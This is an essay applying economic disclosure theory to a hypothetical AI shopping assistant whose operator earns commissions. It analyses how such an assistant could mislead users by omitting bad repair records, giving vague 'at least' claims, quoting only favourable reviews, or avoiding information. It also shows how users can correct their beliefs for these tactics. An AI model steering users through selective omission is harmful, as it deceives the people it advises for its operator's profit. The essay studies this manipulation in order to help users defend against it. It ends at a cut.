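# How users correct for information withheld by a self-interested AI advisor

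## What should a user infer from what an advisor leaves out?

An advisor that gains from a person's decision can mislead that person without stating anything false, by leaving out facts that count against the choice that benefits the advisor. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1970s. Their work, called disclosure theory, asks when someone with verifiable information will reveal it and what other people should conclude when they don't see it. The usual examples are salesmen, firms selling shares, and restaurants with poor hygiene grades. AI systems that recommend products raise the same problem.

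Suppose a user asks an AI shopping assistant to recommend a washing machine. The assistant recommends one model, accurately gives its price, energy rating and spin speed, and links to a shop. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission if the user buys. The assistant has access to repair records for washing machines, but it doesn't say how often this model breaks down. What should the user conclude about the model's repair record?

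Commissions like this one exist in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to take a small fee from the merchant on each purchase that users complete inside its chatbot. Lagonsin's *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (2026) puts the fee at 4% for shops on the Shopify platform, from late January 2026. OpenAI says that the fee does not influence ChatGPT's product results and that items with in-chat checkout get no preference. The washing machine case is therefore hypothetical, and assumes an assistant whose answers are influenced by the commission. These arrangements are still unsettled. In March 2026, Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) described some retailers selling directly inside AI products and others letting users browse there but pay on the retailer's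 own site.

### Missing facts, vague facts and empty claims

Disclosure theory describes a sender, who knows more and chooses what to show, and a receiver, who sees the message and decides. The sender's stake is what it gains if the receiver decides one way rather than another, which here is the commission. The commission goes to the company, not the software, but the two can count as one sender as long as the company has tuned the assistant with its own revenue in mind.

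The sender chooses among pieces of verifiable evidence, which are facts it can show or withhold but cannot falsify. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), one of the two papers that founded the theory, describes a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. A published repair record is also verifiable, because anyone can look it up and someone would soon notice a false figure.

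A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, illustrates the sender's options with a restaurant that has received a hygiene grade of B. The owner can post the grade, lie about it, or keep quiet. A lie might be caught, and truth-in-advertising laws generally prevent it, but the owner can still keep quiet. A message full of facts can also omit the one that matters. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost, including fuel and purchase price. Every number on such a chart may be right while the salesman withholds others.

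An advisor can also be vague, which falls between full disclosure and silence. The other founding paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981), gives the example of a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce. He lies if he claims it weighs two ounces. He tells the truth if he claims it weighs "at least half an ounce", and by Grossman's definition he also tells the truth if he makes no claim. Silence is then the vaguest true report, because it leaves every possibility open. Both papers treat vagueness and silence the same way, so whatever a receiver should conclude from silence has a counterpart for reports that say "at least" or "up to".

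Grossman also considers claims that nobody can check, such as a doctor's announcement that "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" or a seller's promise that a product will make the buyer happy. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that they cost nothing to send and no third party could establish whether they are true. If the shopping assistant calls the washing machine "wonderfully dependable", the user learns nothing from the phrase, because an assistant tuned to earn commissions would say it about a machine with any repair record. Grossman adds that when a seller could back a statement at no cost but does not, buyers should treat him as having made no statement. On that view, the user should treat "wonderfully dependable", given in place of the repair record, as silence about the repair record.

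### The face-value reading and the correction

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change a belief. The user starts with how likely each possibility was beforehand, multiplies that by how likely the exact message received would be if that possibility were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Omissions matter in the second step, because the user has to consider how likely the advisor was to send this message, including what it leaves out, given that the advisor chose it for a reason.

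Suppose that out of 100 washing machines, 50 have a good repair record and 50 have a poor one. The assistant mentions the record for 40 of the good machines but only 5 of the poor ones, so it leaves the record out for 55 machines, 10 good and 45 poor. If the assistant doesn't mention a machine's record, a user should therefore put the chance that the record is poor at 45 in 55, or about 82%. A user who ignores the omission stays at the initial 50%.

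That 50% is the face-value reading, the belief of a receiver who treats what is shown as if no interested party had chosen it. The movement away from it, towards the belief that allows for how the sender chose, is the correction. It is full when the receiver reaches the Bayesian belief, here 82%. Many people will land somewhere in between, and a single number can describe where:

belief = *w* × face-value reading + (1 − *w*) × Bayesian belief

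The naivety weight *w* is 0 when a user fully corrects for what the advisor leaves out and 1 when the user doesn't correct at all. A user who puts the chance of a poor record at 66% has a weight of one half. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) estimate a mixture of this kind from people's guesses in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, an experimental study of silence.

A user can arrive at the face-value reading in two different ways. Anna does not know about the commission. She thinks the assistant is disinterested and sees no reason why it would omit bad repair records more often than good ones, so her conclusion follows from what she believes. Ben knows about the commission but has not connected it to the missing repair record, or has not asked himself what an assistant with that stake would have shown if the record had been good. Both say 50%, so an observer who sees only their answers cannot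 tell the two failures apart. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Telling them about the commission, for example, gives Anna the premise she lacked but tells Ben nothing new.

### How silence unravels

The 82% depended on an assumption about how often the assistant mentions good and poor records. Grossman and Milgrom considered a receiver who has no such assumption and must work out the sender's behaviour from its stake alone. They concluded that the receiver should read silence as the worst possible news.

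A laboratory game that Jin and colleagues built shows the reasoning. Applied to the repair record, the game has five equally likely grades, from 1 (breaks down constantly) to 5 (hardly ever breaks down). The sender knows the grade and can either show it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the grade. The receiver earns more the closer the guess is to the true grade, and the sender earns more the higher the guess, whatever the true grade is. Both players know these rules.

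A receiver who takes silence at face value guesses 3 when the record is hidden, because 3 is the average of the five grades. A sender with a grade 5 machine gets a guess of 5 by showing the record and 3 by hiding it, so it shows the record. A sender with a grade 4 machine also does better by showing it. A sender with a grade 3 machine gets the same guess either way, and senders with grade 1 or 2 machines get a higher guess by hiding the record.

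A receiver who reasons this far should no longer guess 3 when the sender is silent, because only senders with grades 1, 2 and 3 would still stay silent, and those grades average 2. But a sender with grade 3 would rather disclose than have the receiver guess 2, so it discloses too. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a sender with grade 2 also does better by disclosing. Only a sender with grade 1 might then stay silent, so the receiver should guess 1 when nothing is disclosed. The sender with the worst machine gets the same guess whether or not it discloses.

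A sender and a receiver who both reason well reach the last line of this chain at once, and in the washing machine case the user should assume the repair record is as bad as repair records get. Economists call the chain unravelling, a term that Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace to a 1978 paper by W. Kip Viscusi. In their account, the best firm discloses to set itself apart, then the second best has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst is left. The details of the game matter a little at the end of the chain. Jin and colleagues let receivers guess in half units, presumably because with only whole numbers, a receiver facing grades 1 and 2 might as well guess 2 as 1, and a sender with grade 2 would then have no reason to disclose it.

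Milgrom reaches the same result without going through the grades one by one. Applied to the five grades, his proof starts from the fact that a sender can always show its grade. In equilibrium (a state in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour), the receiver therefore never guesses below the true grade. A receiver with correct beliefs is also right on average, so across the five grades the guesses must average 3, just as the grades do. If the guess for one grade were too high, the guess for another would have to be too low, which is already ruled out. So every guess equals the true grade, and no sender hides anything that matters to the decision. Milgrom acknowledges that Grossman had circulated essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

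Milgrom points out that there is another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unreasonable because a buyer who received a precise, verifiable report would hardly ignore it, and he uses a stricter notion of equilibrium that requires the buyer to act on any relevant report. The "extreme skepticism" he recommends applies to what the salesman leaves out, not to the checkable facts he reports. A user who disbelieves even checkable facts because the advisor earns a commission removes the advisor's reason to disclose them.

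The unraveling argument applies to vague reports as well as silence. In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples, and buyers know that he knows the number. If he labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. Grossman's general rule is that buyers should expect the poorest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed. If the assistant says that a washing machine "meets the industry standard for reliability", the user should assume it barely meets the standard.

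Two features of Grossman's model make it fit AI advice better than its age suggests. First, the seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, a case Grossman chose because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead. With no rival to expose an omission and no reputation at risk, only the buyer's suspicion pushes the seller to disclose. Second, the buyer draws the inference from the seller's motive and doesn't need to know how this seller's past silences turned out. A user who knows an assistant's motive could therefore, in principle, draw the same inference in a first conversation.

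### What the argument takes for granted

If unravelling worked as described, users would hardly need protection. Grossman concluded that a law compelling disclosure has no purpose when disclosure costs nothing, though he told readers to treat this conclusion with extreme caution when disclosure has costs. In real markets, sellers do withhold information. Jin and colleagues mention restaurants that did not post their hygiene grades until the law required it, universities that publicised only the rankings in which they did well, and foods that carried no nutritional information until it became compulsory. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the unravelling result and call them "often strong". Four matter most for a user with an AI advisor, and each is somewhat doubtful in that setting.

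The receiver has to reason through the whole chain. A receiver who stops after the first round, having noticed that senders with good grades would disclose, guesses 2. If senders expect that guess, one with grade 1 gains by staying silent and one with grade 2 loses nothing, and when both stay silent the receiver guesses too high on average. Dranove and Jin also mention simpler obstacles, such as consumers ignoring the available information, failing to understand it, or drawing naive conclusions when it is absent. Jin and colleagues found that people in experiments tend not to reach the end of the chain without repeated feedback.

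The user must first notice that something is missing, which is harder with an AI advisor. In the laboratory game, the receiver saw a blank area where the report would have been, and the instructions explained that a blank could only mean the sender had chosen not to report. A chatbot's answer has no such blanks, so a user who has never thought about repair records will not notice that they are missing. There is also no visible gap to reason from when the sender fills the space with the most favourable facts from a larger pool. Grossman argued that a buyer who cares about a few specific facts will simply ask for them, and that compulsory disclosure appears to have benefits when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". A chat user is well placed to ask about the repair record if the question occurs to her, and if the assistant dodges it, she can see that something has been left out.

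Disclosure must also be free and verifiable. Dranove and Jin report the standard result for costly disclosure: only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. In the five-grade example, suppose that showing the record lowers the sender's payoff by three quarters of a grade. Senders with grades 4 and 5 still disclose. In the second round, so does a sender with grade 3, who nets 2.25 by disclosing and would get 2 by staying silent. A sender with grade 2 stays silent, because disclosing nets only 1.25 and silence gets 1.5. Silence then covers grades 1 and 2, and a receiver who guesses 1 has overcorrected. A chatbot can add a sentence with very little effort, but users have limited patience, and a company might reasonably keep answers short for that reason alone. In that case, the milder reading of silence is right, even when there is a commission.

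Verification is a bigger difficulty, because the theory assumes that what the sender shows cannot be false. A language model can produce a wrong repair figure without anyone intending to deceive, and until somebody checks it, a bare figure in a chat answer is closer to cheap talk than to evidence. A link to the published record brings the figure closer to what Grossman and Milgrom had in mind. If users cannot tell reliable figures from unreliable ones, an assistant with a good record gains less by showing it. This makes the first step of the process, disclosure by those with the best records, less certain.

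To read silence as the worst news, the receiver also has to know which news is worst, and that depends on what the sender would like the receiver to believe. In a variation on the washing machine case, the user already owns a machine and asks the same assistant whether to replace it. The commission now comes from a new purchase, so the assistant gains if the old machine looks unreliable. If its answer leaves out the old model's repair record, the user should suspect that the record is good, whereas in the original case the same omission suggested a bad one.

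Real fee arrangements can be harder to read than this. A flat 4% fee on every sale gives the operator a stake in whether the user buys and how much she spends, but little stake in which of two equally priced brands she picks. But according to Lagonsin, the fee applies only to sales completed inside the chat, and Shopify merchants have to opt in to sell there. That would give the operator some reason to favour the merchants that have opted in. OpenAI's assurance covers product results, but OpenAI lists in-chat checkout among the factors ChatGPT considers when it ranks merchants that sell the same product. An ordinary user can't easily find out how much that factor counts, and she may well not know that there is a fee. Her uncertainty about the operator's stake changes what she should infer from an omission, in ways that the basic result does not cover.

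Finally, the receiver must know that the sender has the fact. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and so detects any withholding. In Grossman's orchard example, the buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Without this knowledge, the sender may be silent because he has nothing to show, and the guess of 1 becomes too harsh.

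Of the four assumptions, this is perhaps the least likely to hold for AI advisors. The washing machine case stipulated that the assistant had access to the repair records, but the user cannot see that. A chatbot answers from training data and search results that the user mostly cannot see, and it will sometimes omit a repair record because it never retrieved one. Companies can also deliberately limit what is known. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information when collecting it is costly, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects so that it has fewer findings to publish. A company that runs a shopping assistant could likewise keep repair records out of the sources the assistant searches, so that the assistant has no records to withhold.

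## How large should the correction be when only part of the message is concealed?

A user who reads every omission as the worst possible news will often overcorrect. The worst-case reading is right only if the user knows that the assistant has the missing fact and had room to show it. If the user is unsure of either, the Bayesian belief is usually milder. To calculate it, the user needs to know how likely the assistant is to have the fact, or how many facts it chose from, and may not have that information.

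### When the advisor may not have the fact

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. If unravelling worked, investors would punish silence until managers released everything. Dye's explanation was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or never had one.

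The washing machine case works the same way. Suppose a machine's repair record is a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally likely. The assistant has the record with probability *p*. The user knows *p* but not whether the assistant has the record, and an assistant that lacks the record cannot prove that it does. If the assistant stays silent, the user guesses that the record is *t*. An assistant that has the record gains by showing it if it is better than *t* and by hiding it if it is worse, so *t* is also the cutoff below which that assistant stays silent.

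Silence then has two sources. With probability 1 − *p* the assistant has no record, and the machine is average, at ½. With probability *p* × *t* the assistant has a record below the cutoff, and such records average *t*/2. The user's guess has to equal the average over both:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

Multiplying out leaves *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0. If *s* stands for the square root of 1 − *p*, the positive solution is

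*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*)

If the assistant has the record 75% of the time, *s* is 0.5 and the user should guess 1/3. If it has the record 96% of the time, *s* is 0.2 and the guess falls to 1/6. The face-value reading is 1/2 and the worst case is 0, so the right correction covers one third of that distance at 75% and two thirds at 96%. Even at 99%, the user should guess about 0.09 rather than 0. In this uniform case, *s* is also the share of silences in which the assistant has no record, which is half when *p* is 0.75 and a fifth when *p* is 0.96.

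Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived the condition for the cutoff when quality follows other distributions. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, rearrange it into a balance:

(1 − *p*) × (average quality − *t*) = *p* × (average shortfall below *t*)

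The shortfall is how far the record falls below *t*, or zero if it doesn't. The left side is what assistants without a record lose because the user marks them down from the average to *t*. It equals the right side, which is what assistants with bad records gain by passing as assistants without one.

Gietzmann and Ostaszewski also point out that the equilibrium cutoff minimizes the average quality of the machines the assistant stays silent about. So when *p* is 0.75, a guess below 1/3 is too low whatever cutoff the assistant uses. If a user always assumes the worst and guesses 0, an assistant that expects this will show every record it has and stay silent only when it has none. The machines it is silent about then average 1/2, so her guess is too low by 1/2. If a user instead treats silence as uninformative and guesses 1/2, the assistant hides every record below 1/2. The machines it is silent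 about then average 0.35, so the guess is too high by 0.15. The suspicious user makes the larger error but makes it less often, because the assistant is silent about 25% of machines in her case and 62.5% in the other.

All of this requires the user to know *p*. Dye assumed that investors know it and, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski remark, did not explain how they find out. A chatbot user has only clues, such as the assistant quoting repair records for other brands, which suggests it probably has access to this brand's too. Jung and Kwon describe another clue. If investors learn bad news from elsewhere and the manager then releases information showing that things are less bad than they feared, the manager must have been withholding it. Suppose *p* is 0.75 and the assistant is hiding a record of 0.25. The user then reads in a consumer magazine that the machine ranks in the bottom 30%. On that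 smaller range, the same formula gives a guess of 0.1 after silence, so the assistant now does better by showing the 0.25. This clue is weaker for a chatbot than for a manager, because the chatbot may have found the record only when the user came back with a second question.

The previous section gave another reason for silence, the cost of disclosure, which *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). On the same scale, if showing the record costs the sender 0.1, a silent sender has a record of 0.2 at best, whereas a silent sender that may lack the record could be recommending the best machine on the market.

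### The best facts from a larger pool

An assistant recommending a washing machine may have read dozens of owners' reviews and quoted only one. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models this situation, building on Milgrom's 1981 paper, and tests the model in a laboratory. The sender knows the product's quality and holds *N* pieces of verifiable evidence, each an imperfect signal of that quality. It can show at most *K* of them, a limit that might come from the length of a newspaper column, the space in an advertisement, or a reader's patience. Both sides know *N* and *K*.

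Farina and colleagues focus on the equilibrium in which the sender shows the *K* most favourable of its *N* pieces of evidence, because it is the only equilibrium in which the receiver always responds better to better evidence. When *K* equals *N*, the sender has nothing to put in place of a concealed piece, so the receiver sees a gap. When *N* is much larger than *K*, the sender can fill all *K* places with favourable evidence. The receiver should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. If an assistant quotes three reviews with five, five and four stars, the user should assume the rest have four stars or fewer.

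How much a user should correct for unquoted reviews depends on how many there are. Suppose half of all washing machines are good and half are bad. Owners of a good machine write a favourable review with probability 0.8, and owners of a bad one with probability 0.4. The assistant has read *N* reviews and has room to quote one. It can quote a favourable review unless all *N* are unfavourable, which happens with probability 0.2 to the power *N* for a good machine and 0.6 to the power *N* for a bad one. With three reviews, it has a favourable one to quote for 99.2% of good machines and 78.4% of bad ones. A user who sees a favourable review should therefore believe the machine is good with probability 0.992 ÷ (0.992 + 0.784), or 0.56.

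| Reviews the assistant has read | Chance it can quote a favourable one, good machine | Same, bad machine | Belief after a favourable review | Belief after an unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |

The face-value reading is 0.67 in every row, because a user who neglects selection treats the quoted review as if the assistant had picked it at random. With ten reviews to choose from, almost any machine has a favourable one, so full correction means disregarding the review, and the user should return to her initial 0.50. A user who went further and concluded that the machine was bad would be much more wrong than one who took the review at face value.

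The correction also depends on how much space the assistant has. If it has read three reviews, has space for all three and still quotes only one, the user should count the two missing reviews as unfavourable. Exactly one of three reviews is favourable for 9.6% of good machines and 43.2% of bad ones, so the belief drops to 0.18. The same sentence from the same owner can thus justify a belief of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50 or 0.18. As Farina and colleagues point out about mandatory disclosure, a law requiring advisors to fill the available space would achieve little when *N* is large, because a sender with plenty of favourable evidence fills it anyway.

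A larger pool can make the evidence more or less useful, because Farina and colleagues describe two opposing effects. As *N* grows, senders with bad products can more easily match the evidence that senders with good products show. But when a sender still has to show something unfavourable, the receiver can infer that the product is probably bad, as the last column of the table illustrates. In their laboratory version, evidence comes in four grades, and the top grade turns up 45% of the time in a good state and 10% in a bad one. When the sender may show three pieces, the predicted correlation between the truth and the receiver's guess is 0.70 with a pool of three, rises to 0.85 with a pool of ten, and falls to 0.24 with a pool of fifty. With ten pieces, a sender has three top grades to show about 90% of the time in the good state and about 7% in the bad state, so three top grades are strong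 evidence of a good state. With fifty pieces, a sender in the bad state has them about 89% of the time.

Fishman and Hagerty (1990) had already found that informativeness can rise and then fall when a single fact, either good or bad, is disclosed, and they gave conditions under which it eventually reaches zero. Farina and colleagues extended the result to any *K* and to more grades of evidence. The fall to zero depends on even a bad product being able to have the best possible fact, such as a five-star review. Di Tillio and co-authors (2021) studied evidence that varies continuously and found conditions under which a larger pool always makes the selected facts more informative. A figure with no upper limit, such as the longest time any owner has kept a machine running, might therefore remain informative even when a self-interested assistant selects it.

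### When the user does not know how many facts there were

A user who has no idea what *N* is can't make any of these corrections. An assistant that quotes one favourable review may have read only that one or five hundred, and its answer would look the same, so the right belief could be anywhere from 0.67 down to 0.50.

A user with a rough idea of *N* can average over the possibilities. If she thinks that one review and ten reviews are equally likely, the chance of seeing a favourable one is about 0.90 for a good machine and 0.70 for a bad one, and her belief that the machine is good should be 0.56. The favourable review should also raise her estimate of *N*, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one. She should now put the chance that the assistant had ten reviews at about 62%. Farina and colleagues show, for the simple case with one disclosed fact and two grades of evidence, that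 their main predictions still hold when only the sender knows *N*. The user can therefore still correct for concealment without knowing *N*, but her answer is only as good as her guess about the pool. If the assistant lists the pages it searched, she can use the list to start estimating *N*, although one page may hold a single review or several hundred.

This error differs from those of Anna, who did not know about the commission, and Ben, who knew but did not draw the inference. A third user could know about the commission, reason correctly, and still believe too much because she thinks the pool held three when it held fifty. To an observer, her error would look like Ben's. Farina and colleagues told their participants both *N* and *K* so that any excess optimism would reflect their reasoning and not mistaken beliefs about the pool.

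### A receiver who corrects fully can still be persuaded

A user who knew the assistant's stake, the evidence and the rule by which the assistant chooses what to show would have a naivety weight of zero. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a sender can profit from influencing even this receiver.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half (at exactly one half she could go either way, and is assumed to convict). Without any evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants.

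The prosecutor can do better by choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. His best investigation gives an incriminating result for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge sees 60 incriminating results, half of them from guilty defendants, and convicts in all 60 cases. She knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, and she makes no mistake in reasoning.

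Full correction protects her to some extent, since the prosecutor's investigation leaves her no worse off, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit. Without the investigation, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she is right about 30 of her 60 convictions and all 40 of her acquittals, which also makes 70.

In the five-grade laboratory game of Jin and colleagues, the sender could not have gained this way. The sender's payoff rose steadily with the receiver's guess, so if the receiver had correct beliefs, any gain from a higher guess was offset by a loss from a lower one. The prosecutor's payoff instead jumps when the judge's belief in guilt reaches one half. Raising that belief from 0.3 to 0.5 wins him a conviction, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt him, because she would have acquitted anyway. A user deciding whether to buy a washing machine is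 more like the judge than the receiver, because the user also faces a yes-or-no choice.

The result depends on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the investigation's findings once he has seen them. If he could report incriminating findings in every case, the judge would learn nothing from his reports and acquit everyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that the outcome is the same even if the prosecutor can withhold his findings, as long as whatever he does report is verifiable and the judge knows which investigation he ran. This is because a judge who knows that findings exist can treat the prosecutor's silence as bad news for the prosecution.

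### Does a deployed AI system count as committed?

Kamenica and Gentzkow list situations in which their assumption is reasonable. The law may require the sender to report. A school may adopt a coarse grading scale before it knows how each student will do. An organisation may bind itself by contract or reputation to collect certain information. A company may run a study whose design is public, as when researchers register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Or the receiver may see the whole test herself, as with a free software trial.

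A deployed assistant is most like the school. Before any user asks about a machine, its training and the operator's instructions have already determined how often it will mention a poor repair record. A human salesman can decide to keep an awful record quiet when he discovers it, whereas an assistant that follows a fixed policy applies it to good and bad machines alike, across a very large number of conversations.

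But the judge in the example also knows the prosecutor's rule, while a chatbot user does not know the assistant's. The operator can change the assistant's instructions at any time without telling anyone. So the assistant may well follow a rule, but the user can't use it to interpret what the assistant says. Outsiders could supply part of the missing information by asking the assistant about several hundred machines whose repair records they already have, counting how often it omits good records and how often it omits poor ones, and publishing both rates. Users could then compute a correction like the 82% in the previous section. The rates would be valid only until the next update, and only for questions similar to the ones the testers asked.

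The user would then have a rule that the assistant follows most of the time. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, model this kind of partial commitment. With some probability the report follows the announced rule, and otherwise the sender picks the message. The receiver can't tell which has happened. With the prosecutor's numbers, an investigation that follows its announced rule 80% of the time can still secure convictions in 60 cases out of 100, but only if the rule is stricter and incriminates 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. If the investigation follows the rule less than 4/7 of the time (about 57%), incriminating results no longer persuade the judge and convictions fall to zero. An operator that wants its assistant to persuade careful users therefore has some reason to make its rule believable.

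### Hidden searches, vague claims and chosen ignorance

An advisor may also keep its promise about one piece of evidence but privately look for more. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) model this in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. The sender publicly commits to one test, can then run more tests in private, and chooses which of those further results to show. Their motivating example is drug companies that register some trials in advance, run others after approval, and sometimes conceal the later results.

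Their example can be set in a shop. The user buys nothing if she thinks the chance that a brand is good is below 1/3, a basic model if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and an expensive one above that. After a public test, she puts the chance at 1/2, so she is about to buy the basic model. The assistant could run a conclusive search in private and show her the result only if the brand is good. She would then buy the expensive model if the result were good, and still buy the basic one if the assistant hid a bad result. But a user who suspects this will lower her belief when the assistant shows her no result, and the assistant might not sell even the basic model.

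Dai and colleagues find that the damage comes from the user's uncertainty about how many further tests the assistant could have run. If she knew the maximum, the assistant could run that many uninformative tests and show her all of the results, which would prove that it was hiding nothing. Her uncertainty can hurt the assistant too. If she is uncertain enough, and if the assistant would gain from a private search after its best public test, no equilibrium gives it what it could earn under full commitment. The prosecutor's scheme avoids this problem because no further test would help him. After an incriminating result he already has his conviction, and after an exonerating one the judge is certain that the defendant is innocent. By the same reasoning, private searches should be more of a concern when a user is deciding how much to spend than whether to buy at all.

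Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, ask when a sender can do as well without committing to a disclosure rule as with one. Their sender knows the truth and can make any true statement, however vague. Suppose again that repair records run evenly from 0 to 1 and that the user buys if she expects at least 0.6. If the assistant disclosed every record exactly, it would sell 40% of machines. If it instead described every machine with a record of 0.2 or better as "at least 0.2", it would sell 80%, because those machines average exactly 0.6 and a user who understands the practice would buy. It could sell no more by committing to a rule beforehand. Titova and Zhang show that the sender generally does as well without commitment when the receiver chooses between two actions and quality varies finely enough. The result fails when there are only two possible states, as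 in the prosecutor's case.

Under Grossman's rule from the previous section, the user would expect exactly 0.2 from a machine described as "at least 0.2". However, an assistant whose machine has a record of 0.9 has no reason to disclose it if the vague description is enough to sell the machine. The assistant's practice of giving the vague description is one possible equilibrium. In another, the user reads every vague claim as the worst it allows, so assistants with good records disclose them. In this example, the user benefits from the harsh reading. If she accepts the vague description, the machines she buys are on average only just worth buying, and she would lose nothing by refusing them all. The machines she buys average 0.8 when her suspicion leads assistants to disclose fully.

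An advisor can also influence a careful user by choosing what it finds out. In Escudé's model, the sender privately decides what to investigate and then faces limits on how far it can misreport the findings. If it can prove some news that would improve on the receiver's initial belief, the receiver learns everything the sender learned. The sender's only remaining influence is to choose what not to learn, as a company does when it keeps repair records from its own assistant. Escudé finds that the best limits for the receiver let the sender prove only conclusive good news and leave every weaker claim unverifiable. Partial evidence is then useless to the sender, so it finds out the whole truth and reveals it.

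## What changes when the user does not know whether the advisor has a stake?

The corrections so far assume that the user knows about the commission. Many users of a shopping assistant would have to guess, because some assistants earn nothing from a sale and their answers look no different from the others'. When a repair record is missing, the user has to estimate both how likely the assistant is to lack the record and how likely it is to have a reason to hide it.

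### A stake that may not exist

Suppose the user believes the assistant has a stake with probability λ. An assistant without a stake reports the record whenever it has it. The rest of the cutoff model stays the same. The assistant has the record with probability *p*, and an assistant with a stake hides any record below *t*, the value the user guesses when the assistant reports nothing. Having a stake is independent of having the record.

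The assistant now hides a bad record with probability *p*λ*t* instead of *pt*. Setting the guess equal to the average over all silences, as before, gives

*p*λ*t*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

This is the earlier equation with *p*λ in place of *p* in the first term. The solution keeps its form, *t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), but *s* is now the square root of 1 − *p*′, where

*p*′ = *p*λ/(*p*λ + 1 − *p*)

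An assistant that has the record and no stake is never silent, so the user can leave it out of the calculation. A share *p*′ of the remaining assistants have the record.

The table shows what happens when users hold different views about whether the assistant has a stake. In every case, the assistant does have one and *p* = 0.75.

| User's λ | Guess after silence | Share of machines the assistant is silent about | True average of those machines | Average guess over all machines |
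|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 63% | 0.35 | 0.59 |

A user who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the assistant has a stake guesses 0.41 when the true average is 0.34. A user who rules out a stake guesses 0.50 when the true average is 0.35. The last column shows what the assistant gains from users' doubt about the stake. The machines average 0.50 in every row, but users rate them more highly the less they suspect a stake.

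Silence is also evidence that the assistant has a stake, since an assistant with a stake is silent more often. The user who initially put the chance of a stake at one in three should raise it to 53% after seeing no record. Her guess of 0.41 already takes this into account.

Doubt about the stake still matters when the assistant is very likely to have the record. If *p* is 0.96, a user with λ = 1/3 should guess 0.25, while a user who is certain of the stake should guess 0.17. The difference disappears only if the user knows that the assistant has the record. An assistant without a stake would then have shown it, so any λ above zero, even 0.01, leads to a guess of 0, which is the full unravelling result.

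### Two failures that give the same answer

A user's belief after silence now depends on her λ as well as her naivety weight *w*, because λ determines the Bayesian belief in the earlier formula. Anna, who doesn't know about the commission, has λ = 0 and *w* = 0. Ben, who knows about it but infers nothing from the advisor's silence, has λ = 1 and *w* = 1. Both guess 0.50. Anna reasons correctly, but her guess is wrong because she starts from a false premise.

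The overlap also occurs between these extremes. Clara thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the advisor has a stake, reasons perfectly and guesses 0.41. Someone who is certain of the stake and has a naivety weight of 0.49 also guesses 0.41. An experimenter who assumed that everybody knew about the stake would classify Clara as about half naive. To measure *w*, the experimenter has to tell people what the stake is or ask them how likely they think it is that the advisor has one.

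Clara also differs from Anna. If a third of assistants really have a stake, Clara's guess is about 0.08 too high when the assistant has a stake and 0.09 too low when it doesn't, but it is right on average across all silences. Thinking harder can't improve her guess, but learning which assistants have a stake would cut her average squared error (the squared distance between guess and truth, averaged over all machines) from 0.0286 to 0.0262, about 8%.

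Because the user suspects that the assistant may have a stake, she undervalues the machines of assistants that have none. Her guesses for these machines average 0.48, although their true average is 0.50, like that of the others. An operator that takes no commission therefore has some reason to prove it, if it can do so in a way users believe.

### Why an interested advisor admits some drawbacks

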